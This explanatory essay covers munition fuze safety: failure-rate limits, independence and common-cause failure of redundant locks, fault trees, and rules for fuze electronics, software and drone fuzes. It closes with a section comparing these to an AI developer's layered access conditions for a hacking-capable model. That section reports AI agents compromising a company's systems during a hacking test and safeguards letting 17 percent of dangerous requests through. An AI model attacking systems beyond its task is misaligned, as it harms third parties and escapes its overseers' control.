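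A second arming environment that only confirmed the launch would not have helped Tang. The two-environment rule protects against a munition that arms without being fired, but Tang's torpedo was fired correctly and then went the wrong way. Judging distance by flow past the munition is less of a weakness in a mortar fuze such as the M734, because a mortar shell has no steering to turn it back towards the crew.

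An arming run of 400 yards would have saved Tang, because the torpedo would still have been unarmed when it struck. Tang fired at that night's targets from between 600 and 1,400 yards, so its torpedoes would still have armed before reaching them. But the longer run would have ruled out shots from under 400 yards, and a torpedo that circled more widely could still have armed before it returned.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* attributes the loss of another American submarine, USS Tullibee, to a circling torpedo seven months before Tang's loss. It adds that the Navy never completely fixed the older Mark 14 torpedo's tendency to run in circles. Tang's torpedo was a newer type, the Mark 18. When the Navy wrote its damage report, its Bureau of Ordnance was developing a device to prevent circular runs, which addressed the torpedo's path rather than the length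 of its arming run.

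## What do two independent safety features achieve in numbers?

Two safety features that each fail one time in a thousand can together reduce the risk of accidental arming to one in a million, but only if they fail independently. If 5% of each feature's failures came from a cause that defeats both, the risk would be about fifty times higher.

### The limits for each phase

MIL-STD-1316 limits how often a fuze may arm too early and, separately, how often it may function too early, which means setting off its explosive train. The Department of Defense laid down these limits in revision E, and the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center gave the same figures in 2024:

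| Phase | Arming | Functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

A weapon without a launch tube skips the middle row.

The limit on arming becomes a thousand times looser between the first phase and the last, probably because a launch is supposed to release the locks, which leaves fewer of them in place during flight. An explosion inside the tube could kill the crew, and the limit on functioning stays at one in a million until the munition has left it. If fuzes armed in the tube at the full permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, at most one in a hundred of the armed fuzes could go off there without exceeding the limit on functioning.

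The limits apply per fuze, not per hour, so the first limit has to cover all the years in storage. Sauerlaender tells analysts to assume a service life of at least 20 years, even if the contract specifies only ten. Over 20 years, one failure in a million fuzes equals one failure in about 175 billion hours.

Storage can add more to a part's chance of failure than flight does, because it lasts much longer. Sauerlaender describes a very reliable missile part that is sensitive to stress. During launch and flight, it fails 5,000 times as often per hour as in a depot. But the flight lasts only two minutes, so it accounts for 0.05 percent of the part's total chance of failure, while storage on the ground accounts for 53 percent. An analyst who counted only the flight would overestimate the safety of a device by three to five orders of magnitude.

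The limit also applies to the weapon as a whole. Fowler points out that if a warhead has two firing units, each may fail at most once in two million times, and the allowance shrinks further with every additional unit.

### Why nobody can test for one in a million

Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

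(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a rate of 1 in a million.

Sauerlaender's table gives somewhat different numbers, 3,838 and 3,841,597, for a test that allows up to one failure. The standard formula for that case gives about 4,700 and 4.7 million. Under any of these figures, only the smaller test is feasible.

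According to Fowler, a safety and arming device cost between $500 and $15,000 in the late 1990s. At those prices, 3,000 devices would cost $1.5 million to $45 million, and 3 million would cost $1.5 billion to $45 billion. Each trial would also have to reproduce everything that might happen to a fuze before launch, including decades of storage and rare accidents.

Routine testing is much smaller in scale. An independent laboratory tests 15 randomly chosen devices from each finished production lot under extreme conditions. If all 15 pass, that rules out only failure rates above about 18 percent. Fowler acknowledges that the sample is "not statistically adequate to describe the entire lot", but considers larger destructive tests uneconomical and unnecessary. The Navy relies instead on many inspections during manufacture to confirm that each device matches the design.

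Inspections and standard tests can miss an unexpected fault. Fowler describes a launch latch that a technician accidentally hardened during heat treatment. Tiny cracks formed when the metal cooled, and the technician did not report the mistake. The latch later broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed all the tests in MIL-STD-331, the military's standard fuze tests.

### Two locks at one in a thousand

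With two locks, engineers can avoid most of the testing. If each lock fails once in a thousand times and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Designers can both achieve and demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000, according to Fowler, and Sauerlaender calls this the easiest way to show that a device meets the limit.

Testers could run 3,000 trials on each lock, 6,000 in all, instead of 3 million on the complete device. Each result has a 5 percent chance of being misleading, so they could be only about 90 percent sure that both locks met the target, compared with 95 percent for a single test.

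However, the 6,000 trials provide no evidence that the two locks fail independently. They measure how often each lock fails by itself, but not how often one event defeats both. To measure that directly, testers would need to expose complete fuzes to realistic conditions and count how often both locks failed. Showing that this happens less than once in a million times would again take 3 million trials.

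### What the Mark series record proves

Years of service provide evidence of how all of a device's locks perform together under real handling, which separate tests of each lock cannot provide. The Navy's Mark series is the best example.

By the 3/*n* rule, its 175,000 devices without a safety failure are compatible with a rate as high as 1.7 in 100,000, or 17 times the permitted rate. A series that exactly met the target would have had an 84 percent chance of no failures, and one with ten times the permitted rate would still have had a 17 percent chance. The record is good evidence against a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, but it can't show whether a device meets the target or misses it by a factor of ten.

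Even these figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that all the devices share a single design. The series is a family of models, so a weakness in a less common model could have gone unnoticed. The second is that someone would have detected every failure. A device that armed inside a warhead but never went off might have escaped notice.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers distinguish common-cause failures from common-mode failures. Janow defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail because of a single cause, such as heat. The components may fail in different ways. In a common-mode failure, the components fail in the same way, but possibly for different reasons.

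In a common-cause failure, one event makes both locks fail, though not necessarily in the same way. For example, a fire might soften one lock's spring and short-circuit the other's switch. It is a common-mode failure when two switches both stick closed, even if one stuck because of corrosion and the other because of a manufacturing defect.

Multiplying the two features' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer when a shared cause can make both fail. Two switches that stick closed for unrelated reasons still fail independently, even though they fail in the same way. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on how the features fail. If heat jams both locks shut, the munition becomes a dud, but if it releases both, the munition arms.

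Fowler uses "common mode" for what Janow calls "common cause". Fowler considers these failures as bad as a single-point failure, in which one failed element defeats the whole system. The plans for revision F, as Janow presented them, required designers to minimise the potential for common-cause failures in at least two of the safety features.

The beta-factor model gives a simple estimate of the damage. Reliability engineers use it for groups of components that might fail together. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes it as the most basic model of its kind and explains that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. For two locks, the chance that both fail is approximately

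*P* ≈ *p*² + *βp*

Here *p* is the chance that one lock fails, and *β* is the share of its failures whose cause defeats both locks. The *p*² term covers separate failures that coincide, and *βp* covers failures from a shared cause.

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.05, coincidence contributes 1 failure in a million and shared causes contribute 50, for a total of 51 in a million. To keep the shared part within one in a million, *β* must be no more than 0.001, which means that at most one in a thousand of a lock's failures can have a cause that also defeats the other lock. Even then the total is 2 in a million. Reducing the total to one in a million with the same *β* would require each lock to fail no more than about once in 1,600 times.

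### How large is the shared part in practice?

Nuclear power plants offer some of the best data on shared failures because they rely on duplicate equipment and their operators have recorded its failures for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from American plants between 2006 and 2020. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, it estimates that about 1.1 percent of failure events in a pair disable both pumps. When the cause is environmental, such as heat, vibration or debris, the estimate is 3.5 percent.

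These percentages count events, whereas *β* counts the failures of individual components. An event that disables both pumps includes two component failures, so *β* is nearly twice as large, at about 0.021 for all causes and 0.067 for environmental ones. The table shows what such values would mean for two locks that each fail once in a thousand times:

| *β* | Basis for the value | Both locks fail, per million |
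|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete independence | 1 |
| 0.001 | Shared part just within the limit | 2 |
| 0.021 | Pumps, all causes (Ma and colleagues) | 22 |
| 0.05 | The example above | 51 |
| 0.067 | Pumps, environmental causes (Ma and colleagues) | 68 |

Fuze locks should be less likely to fail together than duplicate pumps, which are often of the same type, because a fuze's locks have to respond to different physical conditions and usually work in different ways. But the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says components likely to fail together are usually similar in ways such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The two locks in a fuze serve the same purpose, sit in the same crate for 20 years and often come from the same factory. To meet the target, their *β* would have to be about 20 times lower than that of the pumps.

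The Mark series record offers a rough check on *β*. If each lock failed once in a thousand times, the absence of accidents would imply, at 95 percent confidence, that *β* was below about 0.016. That limit would be slightly better than the figure for the pumps but still 16 times too high to show that the target was met. If the locks were more reliable, the record would put an even looser limit on *β*.

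Measuring *β* precisely enough is no easier than testing the whole device. To show that it is below 0.001, engineers would need to examine about 3,000 lock failures and find no shared cause among them. At one failure per thousand trials, collecting that many would take 3 million trials. Ma and colleagues face a similar problem with American plants, where recorded common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. They warn that the lack of failures is making future estimates harder.

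A third lock helps little if the same cause defeats it too. In the example with *β* = 0.05, it would reduce coincidental failures from one in a million to one in a billion, but the 50 shared failures per million would remain, so the total would fall only from 51 per million to 50. This estimate is pessimistic, because a cause that defeats two locks might not defeat a third of a different kind. Better locks would help more, but each would have to fail no more than once in 50,000 times to bring the total down to one in a million. The same calculation applies to any set of safeguards with a shared weakness, including those on an AI model.

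### One voltage and one housing

Fowler gives an example of an electronic fuze whose inputs appear to be independent. The fuze receives three steady voltages. The 28-volt signal indicates that the missile has power, the 15-volt signal that the crew intends to launch, and the 10-volt signal that the missile has made its first manoeuvre. If a fault puts 28 volts on the input lines, the fuze reacts as though the conditions for arming have been met.

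The signals represent different events, since a missile can have power without manoeuvring and a crew can intend to launch before the missile has moved. But the fuze senses only voltages, and one stray voltage can imitate all the signals. If such a fault occurred in 1 in 10,000 missiles, the fuze would arm by accident in at least 100 of every million missiles, however reliable its individual switches were. Fowler proposes using signals with distinctive features that the fuze can verify and that a stray voltage would be unlikely to reproduce.

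Fowler explains that two mechanical locks are not independent if both depend on the strength of one housing, because a broken housing could release both. Fowler's definition of a safety feature includes everything the feature needs to prevent arming. For an acceleration lock, this means the moving weight, its springs, and the relevant parts of the rotor and housing. If engineers make a complete list of parts for each lock, any part on both lists is a possible common cause of failure.

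Fowler accepts that total independence is impossible, since the locks share a fuze. Designers can reduce the dependence by separating the locks physically and giving them different arming conditions, parts and types of energy. Sauerlaender adds that each lock must hold the barrier directly. If one lock only holds another lock in place, the barrier is free as soon as the lock that touches it breaks, so the design has a single-point failure despite its two locks.

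Sauerlaender applies similar reasoning to inspections. If the same person does the same check three times, the chance of missing a fault hardly falls, because whatever caused the first mistake is likely to cause the next two. Three people using three different methods are much more likely to catch the fault.

### Fault trees

A real fuze has many parts that can fail in many combinations, so engineers organise the calculation as a fault tree. They put the accident they want to prevent at the top, usually premature arming or an early explosion, and work down through the failures that could lead to it. The tree connects these failures with two main kinds of gate:

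- An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen. For two independent failures with probabilities *A* and *B*, the result is *A* × *B*.
- An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent failures, the result is *A* + *B* − *AB*.

The Armaments Center illustrates the gates with coins. The chance that two people both get heads is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Adding their probabilities to find the chance that at least one gets heads gives 100 percent, and adding a third person's gives an impossible 150 percent. The correct answer for two people is 75 percent, which comes from subtracting the 25 percent overlap where both get heads. When the probabilities are small, the overlap is negligible, so analysts can usually just add.

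Suppose a fuze has two independent locks. Each lock has ten parts, and each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a way that releases its lock. Any one of these failures is enough to release the lock (an OR gate), so each lock has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that both locks fail (an AND gate) is about 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that both locks depend on a housing that breaks once in 100,000 times. Its failure alone would cause the accident, so it joins the tree through an OR gate at the top and raises the total to 11 in a million. An analyst can see the problem in the tree before adding the numbers, because there is no AND gate between the housing and the accident.

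According to the Armaments Center, the main purpose of a fault tree analysis is to find such weaknesses, and the tree should show that the design has no single-point failures. The Center advises analysts to judge the design itself, without giving it credit for a good production record. It also considers that a result that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion fails to serve the purpose of the analysis.

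A carelessly drawn fault tree can hide a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stray voltage that releases both locks. An analyst who lists the voltage separately under each lock and multiplies the two branches treats it as two independent events, with a joint probability of 1 in 100 million. Because a single event releases both locks, the actual risk is 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

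### Why the result depends on the assumptions

The standard requires designers to calculate the failure rate for every phase and to verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". The accuracy of the calculation depends on the probabilities used, many of which are estimates. For a preliminary fault tree, Sauerlaender suggests giving each fault a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the part, and then multiplying it by a safety factor of five. For a fuze with two locks, the factor applies twice, so the calculated failure rate is 25 times higher. To meet the limit, each lock would then need an estimated failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

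People are much less reliable than parts. Sauerlaender puts the chance of human error at no less than 1 in 100 per action and calls even that very optimistic. Under stress it can rise to several in ten. If one safety feature depends on a single human action, the other's failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Sauerlaender strongly advises designers to remove human actions from the safety system as far as possible.

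Analysts can simplify the calculation by assuming that a complicated part of the device is certain to fail, as Army reviewers do with some software, and checking whether the other safeguards still meet the limit. This also makes the analysis more cautious.

Manufacturers also have a reason to make the numbers look better. Sauerlaender reports that when a design comes out close to the limit, companies sometimes switch to more favourable data or scaling factors to avoid a redesign. Experts usually notice and then place little confidence in the analysis. The rules leave some room for this. The Armaments Center noted in 2024 that no single standard properly documented how to build a fault tree for a fuze, and in August 2026 Ostar-Exel and Picinic still listed a joint procedure as in preparation.

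Even an honest analysis covers only the failures that someone has thought of. The Armaments Center's briefing describes unexpected failures, most involving human factors, from its presenter's 40 years of experience. In one case, certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass". An analyst would probably have counted the inspection as a protection against failure and not listed the inspector's mark as a cause.

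## What do fuze designers require of electronics and software?

An electronic safety and arming device without a barrier stays safe because its firing circuit holds no energy. Fuze designers have to use three switches to keep energy out of that circuit and control them with separate signals and separate logic devices, so that no single component can arm the weapon. When Army analysts calculate the risk of an accident, they assume the software will fail.

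### Three switches in place of a barrier

The electrical pulse that starts the explosive train comes from a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, and the capacitor stays empty until arming. Fowler describes a typical design, in which power has to pass two static switches and one dynamic switch to reach the capacitor:

1. The device senses the launch, and one static switch closes.
2. After launch it senses a different environment, and the other static switch closes.
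3. When the delay for safe separation is over, the dynamic switch starts to work and the capacitor charges. This switch needs evidence of both environments as well.
4. The fuze counts as armed once the voltage is high enough that it might set off the explosive.

A static switch closes once and stays closed. According to Fowler, failing closed is one of the two most common ways for such a switch to fail, and power then flows just as it would after a launch. A dynamic switch has to keep opening and closing, because it feeds a transformer that passes energy on only while the current is changing. If the switch sticks open, no current flows, and if it sticks closed, the current becomes steady, so the transformer passes nothing on in either case.

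The Navy's safety board accepts two static switches in place of one dynamic switch or one mechanical lock. Designers may therefore use two mechanical locks, two dynamic switches, one of each, or one dynamic switch with two static ones.

A dynamic switch is still dangerous if something other than a launch can operate it. Electronic circuits often contain clocks that produce regular pulses, and a stray clock signal could drive the switch. Janow writes in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* that the safety and arming device must not contain any system clock that runs at a frequency that could drive the switch. The switch's driving circuit must also not fail in a way that makes it pulse on its own.

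The Army's board forbids using one signal to enable more than one static switch. This guards against faults such as the stray 28 volts in Fowler's example, which imitated several arming conditions at once. Designers also have to divide the control circuit physically into at least two parts, so that no part can arm the device alone. Janow specifies that the circuit's layout must guarantee this, whatever the design of the parts. A chip with a faulty program might send every signal it can, but it would have no connection through which to complete the arming. Heat, impact or an electrical fault must not be able to bypass the division.

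The board prefers self-tests that check only whether the circuits are connected, without operating the safety features or powering more of the logic than necessary. A fuller test would give better evidence that the device will work, but would remove some of the protection while it ran.

### From a ban to a 500-volt limit

Regulators took years to accept fuzes without a barrier. As Janow recounts, the Navy's 1967 standard banned them even if they contained only insensitive explosives. Revision A of MIL-STD-1316 allowed one kind in 1970, on several conditions. Revision B withdrew that permission in 1977 and put the subject in its notes, with a warning that nobody had yet established safety requirements for such systems. Revision C allowed them again in 1984, with detailed rules.

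One of the 1970 conditions was that no 500-volt signal could set off the first element. The 1984 and 1991 revisions tightened the details of this limit but kept it at 500 volts. Janow believes the drafters wanted to exclude an older type of initiator that fired at low voltages, and that 500 was the "lowest voltage everyone present could agree to".

Janow saw no compelling reason to change the threshold, and argued that it would become a variable if the drafters kept changing it. The number came from a compromise, but a fixed limit gives designers something definite to test against and makes it harder to argue for an exception when a design falls slightly short.

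### Five kinds of signal

The switches protect the crew only if the signals that close them are genuine. Fowler prefers the fuze to contain its own sensors. Where that is not feasible, the safety of the design depends on the form in which the evidence of launch reaches the fuze. Fowler distinguishes five types:

| Type | What reaches the fuze | Fowler's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple | The direct output of a sensor, or a single change from off to on | Most designers prefer it. If the signal is a common one, its sensor should serve only the fuze |
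| 2. Dynamic | A signal that changes over time in an expected pattern, such as the output of an alternator on a turbine engine | Best when only flight can produce the pattern |
| 3. Synthetic | A similar pattern that a computer program generates | Acceptable only if there is no other way |
| 4. Intelligent | A computer-generated signal with added information that the fuze can verify | Worth the complexity if the sensors are remote and their signals lack distinctive features |
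| 5. Processed | A coded message that the environments have met their thresholds | Useful for weapons with several firing units, at some cost in safety and money |

The types of signal differ in how much the fuze can check. A fuze that receives raw acceleration readings can compare their strength, duration and timing with those of a real launch, while one that receives a coded message that the launch has happened can check only that the code is correct. Fowler considers a design unacceptable if the fuze cannot validate its signals at all, because engineers then have almost no way to determine its failure rate.

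### One computer, two synthetic environments

Fowler describes a design that uses a guided missile's existing guidance computer, so the fuze doesn't need a second set of sensors. The computer tracks the events of the flight and generates two synthetic signals, one for each arming environment. The fuze checks the signals' thresholds, order and timing before it arms.

This design appears to satisfy the two-environment rule, but both signals come from the same computer. Fowler objects that the fuze cannot distinguish valid signals from those of "an out-of-control computer". If a technician ran a simulated flight on the ground and the output reached the fuze by mistake, both signals would arrive at the right strength, in the right order and at the right interval. Checks on order and timing help against a fall or a gust of wind, which are unlikely to imitate a whole launch, but not against a program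 that can reproduce every step of one.

In a fault tree, the computer would bypass the AND gate between the two locks. The chance of accidental arming would be at least as high as the chance that the computer wrongly generates both signals. Fowler concludes that the computer would need a safety failure rate of no more than one in a million to meet the safety limit. Two independent features would each need only one in a thousand, so the shared computer has to meet a standard a thousand times stricter, even though it is much more complicated than an acceleration switch. Fowler says the cost is prohibitive in most cases and that the design, which looked workable in theory, has proved impractical.

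One way to keep the guidance computer in the system but rely on it less is to have it send an intelligent signal, which includes unique information from each sensor. The coding has to be secure enough that a malfunctioning computer could not produce a valid signal for an event that never happened.

Janow recommends sending the raw sensor data to the fuze's own logic. The data may pass through the guidance computer if the computer does not modify it. If the computer processes the data, the computer becomes critical to safety, and certifying it is "expensive and cumbersome". The board believes that processing the data in the fuze adds little cost or complexity. But the fuze still depends on the computer to pass the data on unchanged, so it needs a way to detect alterations. The board still most prefers separate sensors for guidance and arming.

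### The dispute over a single coded command

Some warheads have several firing units, which set off the explosive at different points. Designers can use one central safety unit, which senses the launch and sends each firing unit a coded command to arm. Fowler calls this the most controversial of the arrangements.

Critics argue that one command at the wrong time could arm the warhead before it is safe. Defenders reply that a false command would take two failures, because the central unit would have to send a signal at the wrong time and the signal would have to carry the correct code. Fowler thinks engineers have to examine the final circuit for a single-point failure to settle the argument, because a block diagram isn't enough.

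The defenders have a strong case when the error comes from electrical noise, since a random signal would match a 32-bit code, for example, only about once in four billion times. Their case is much weaker when the central unit itself makes the mistake, because it would attach the correct code to a wrong command. The code identifies the source of the command but does not confirm that the missile has been launched. For the two failures to be independent, the part that supplies the code would need its own evidence of launch.

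Fowler rejects distributed fuzing for a warhead with only one firing unit, because the added complexity would bring no benefit, but expects it to become more common as warheads need more firing units. *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards*, a 2015 briefing by Lalbahadur, lists guidelines for such systems among the documents that the Department of Defense was drafting, and they came out in October 2019. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines For the Design of Low Voltage Command-Arm (LVCA) Distributed Fuzing Systems* (2019) reproduces a passage under which the services' safety authorities review the designs and each programme consults them on how the guidance applies. The Department has therefore accepted the arrangement in principle, subject to review of each design.

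### Software that counts as already failed

Fault trees need a failure probability for every part, which is hard to assign to software. Engineers can measure how often a spring breaks. A programming error, however, is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so the probability of failure depends on how often those inputs will occur. Engineers cannot estimate that well for inputs that nobody has thought of.

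According to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, guidance from the Army's board assigns software and microprocessor logic failure probabilities "on the order of 100%". This is a worst-case assumption, not an estimate of how often software fails, and it requires analysts to find out whether the fuze would still be safe if the software failed.

Two invented examples show the effect. Suppose a program controls only the firing signal, and locks outside its control fail once in a million times. The chance of an accidental explosion is

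1 × 0.000001 = 0.000001

which meets the limit. Now suppose the program controls one of two locks, and the other fails once in a thousand times. The chance that both locks release is

1 × 0.001 = 0.001

which is a thousand times too high. The program may be excellent, but it earns no credit in the calculation.

The same assumption lets analysts remove everything beneath the program from the fault tree, a step the Armaments Center calls pruning. They may do this only if an AND gate combines the program with something that rarely fails and the result meets the limit, which is possible with a software-controlled trigger.

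Designers may still use software in a safety feature. The plans for revision F, which Janow presented in 2012, required them to analyse and test any software that directly controlled such a feature. They had to show that no design weakness, credible software failure or hardware fault that spread through the software could compromise the feature. This requirement is compatible with assuming that software always fails if the tests are an extra precaution and do not lower the failure probability assumed in the fault tree. Together, the two policies encourage designers to use simple, fixed circuits wherever these are enough.

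### Isolation and the rules for logic devices

The same plans required functional isolation, meaning that other processes in the munition must not control or operate the safety features. If designers could not achieve this, every component that was not isolated, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the fuze standard. The designers would also have to explain the exception to the reviewers and show that the fuze was still safe. A missile maker whose guidance computer helps enable a safety feature could therefore have to certify that computer to the fuze standard.

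Fowler gives a practical reason for keeping the safety and arming device separate. The device's safety and reliability requirements already conflict, and each added function makes a satisfactory compromise much harder to find. Extra functions also draw attention away from safety and make it harder for managers to justify the cost of conservative design.

A separate manual covers logic devices, which range from simple circuits to microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip. Hughes (2007), in *The DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group's (FESWG) Technical Manual*, gives the reasons for an early version. Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, explains the changes four years later. The main rules are:

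- Designers must use the least complex device that can practically do the job, because a complex one may have modes of operation that nobody has recognised.
- Nobody may be able to reprogram the device, and no credible environment may alter it.
- If all the safety features use logic devices, at least two features must use dissimilar ones. Where practical, one feature should use discrete components instead of a programmable chip.
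- The logic for each of those features must be physically and functionally separate.
- Designers must disclose and analyse every function in a device, and disable those needed only for programming and testing.
- The safety logic should receive power as late in the launch as practical.

Using two dissimilar chips reduces the risk that both share a manufacturing fault or a design error, but it doesn't help if the engineers who programmed them worked from the same mistaken specification.

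The 2007 version of the manual banned reconfigurable devices. By 2011 the manual still preferred fixed devices but allowed some types of memory that store data as electric charge. Because that charge can leak away, a separate, dedicated device must help confirm that the contents are still correct before the safety function starts.

The 2011 version also states that a single fault or shared cause should be able to shorten the arming delay only at or near the delay's intended end. Designers prefer independent timers, and they should make the shortest delay the hardware allows as long as is practical. A wrong setting might then arm the munition slightly early, but not while it is leaving the launcher.

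The current manual is the Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), known as JOTP-051, which kept the 2011 requirements unchanged. It warns that "all logic devices can be implemented in an unsafe manner", so a designer who picks a suitable chip still has to show that the whole feature is safe. Ostar-Exel and Picinic reported in August 2026 that a revision was in progress.

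### How much of the 2012 draft survived

Janow's 2012 briefing described a draft, and revision F did not come out until 2017. Lalbahadur's 2015 briefing listed the revision among "imminent" publications and summarised some of its changes, and Lalbahadur's quiz for fuze engineers reproduces the foreword of the published revision. Both agree with the main points of the draft:

| Draft of 2012 | Later accounts |
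|---|---|
| At least three energy breaks, including one static and one dynamic | Three switches are mandatory (2015). The foreword lists significant changes to the rules on energy interrupters |
| Functional isolation of safety features | Control of safety logic must be "dedicated and isolated" (2015) |
| At least two separate logic devices | The revision invokes JOTP-051 (2015), which requires dissimilar devices in at least two features if all of them use logic |
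| No fixed limit of 30 minutes for draining the firing energy after a failure | The 30-minute limit is gone (2015). The foreword lists a clarification on draining the energy |

The draft let designers choose whether the third switch was static or dynamic. The more specific rule of two static switches and one dynamic switch comes from the Army board's 2011 guidelines, which cite the NATO standard as its source.

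The draft also exempted fuzes that collect all their firing energy after launch from its requirement for three energy breaks. These fuzes have no source of firing energy while in storage, so they have less need for switches to hold that energy back. Revision E had already treated them separately. In the text that eMilSpec reproduces, such a fuze must not arm until it has verified a proper launch.

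### Thirty days to answer a drone request

Small armed drones have put these rules under pressure. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo the Secretary of Defense signed on 10 July 2025, aims to give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. It orders weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones.

The deadline requires only a response, so a board could comply by rejecting the design or asking for more tests. The same paragraph calls for the "safe weaponization" of drones. But the memo also describes risk-avoidance as the major risk, and directs the Department to rate programme executives on speed, flexibility and responsiveness. A board that often refuses will face pressure from those executives. It will also have to work faster, since the Army's board reviewed designs quarterly, according to Janow's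 2011 account. Janow's chart of the process includes a point where the official in charge of a programme decides whether to proceed without certification.

One of the memo's other aims conflicts with established fuze practice. The Department of Defense wants troops to be able to update drone software within hours, but JOTP-051 bars reprogrammable logic from safety features. Functional isolation can resolve this conflict, because troops can update the flight software as often as they like if it has no control over the fuze.

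The memo also calls for payloads that troops can swap in the field, which is harder to reconcile with fuze practice because the Army's board certifies a fuze for one configuration and one application. A drone launched by catapult gives its fuze a clear acceleration to sense, but one that rises gently from the ground does not. A fuze that works safely on the first drone might never arm on the second, and making it sensitive enough for the second might let it arm too easily on the first.

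The services have responded with new guidance. In their briefing, Ostar-Exel and Picinic list JOTP-057, which covers "safe and recoverable" remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, among recent accomplishments. They separate mandatory fuze requirements, such as MIL-STD-1316, from guidance for drones, which designers use where it applies. A NATO counterpart to JOTP-057, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026.

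A drone may return to its crew with its warhead unused, so it needs a recoverable fuze that can become safe again, and the crew needs good evidence that it has done so. Most fuzes do not have to meet this requirement. A shell never comes back, and the missile fuze that Fowler describes locks itself in the armed position. The dispute over the coded command also arises again with remote control, since a correct code can show that an arming command came from the operator's equipment but not that the drone is far enough away.

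DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) reports that the National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 companies, universities and other organisations, is trying to agree on a few common fuze designs. Its director, Ben Harris, compares the goal to the standard rail on which soldiers mount sights and other accessories on rifles. He expects the government to guard safety "jealously" and manufacturers to object that some requirements would slow production, until the two sides settle on a few concepts that are both safe and quick to make. A common mount would make it easier to attach a munition to many kinds of drone, but the fuze would still need evidence of launch that suits each of them. Harris said that modified versions of fuzes already known to be safe could be ready in about 12 months, and that new types for larger munitions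 would be more complicated.

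## What conditions do AI developers now set before a dangerous capability can be used?

OpenAI requires customers to pass every one of several checks before they can use its models' strongest hacking abilities. To prevent biological misuse by the general public, however, it relies mainly on software that has to recognise dangerous requests. In an outside test of the GPT-6 Astra model, these safeguards let through 17 percent of the requests they should have refused.

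### Why a developer restricts its own model

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one lab test, it took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

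OpenAI guards against the danger that someone might use Astra for an attack, and the danger that Astra might attack something by itself while doing another task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident of the second kind, in which AI agents other than Astra compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

Security teams need many of the same abilities as attackers. Before they spend time on a flaw, they often want a small working attack as proof that someone could exploit it. OpenAI therefore tries to limit such work to people with a legitimate reason for it.

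### Conditions for using the hacking abilities

By late November 2026, OpenAI's access programme, called Daybreak or Trusted Access for Cyber, offered two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for routine defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and research into new flaws, and with few exceptions is open only to organisations. The rules are stricter for the most capable models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, only Red reduces refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

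These are the main conditions:

| Condition | What it checks | Who operates it | If it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who the applicant is | OpenAI | No approval, and support staff cannot overrule the result |
| Approved purpose | What work the applicant plans to do | OpenAI | No approval |
| Account security (individuals) | Whether the account has a physical security key | OpenAI and the user | Access ends, and the user has to reapply |
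| Administrator's switch (organisations) | Whether this team or project may use Daybreak | The customer | Standard safeguards or no access |
| Request setting | Whether the user has turned Daybreak on | The user | Standard safeguards or no access |
| Network address (GPT-6 Cyber) | Where the request comes from | OpenAI | The request fails |

For individuals, the identity check includes a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

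A request to GPT-6 Cyber must meet several conditions at once. OpenAI must have approved the organisation for Red and, separately, for this model. An owner of the organisation's account must have switched Red on for a particular project. The request must carry that project's key, name the model, select Red and come from an approved network address. Engineers call this arrangement an interlock. An outsider would have to get past every condition, as with the locks in a fuze, but one dishonest employee of an approved customer might already meet them all.

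Like a fuze, the system is also locked by default. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator and then a user turn it on. If individual users let their account security lapse, they lose access, and correcting the settings does not restore it. They have to verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

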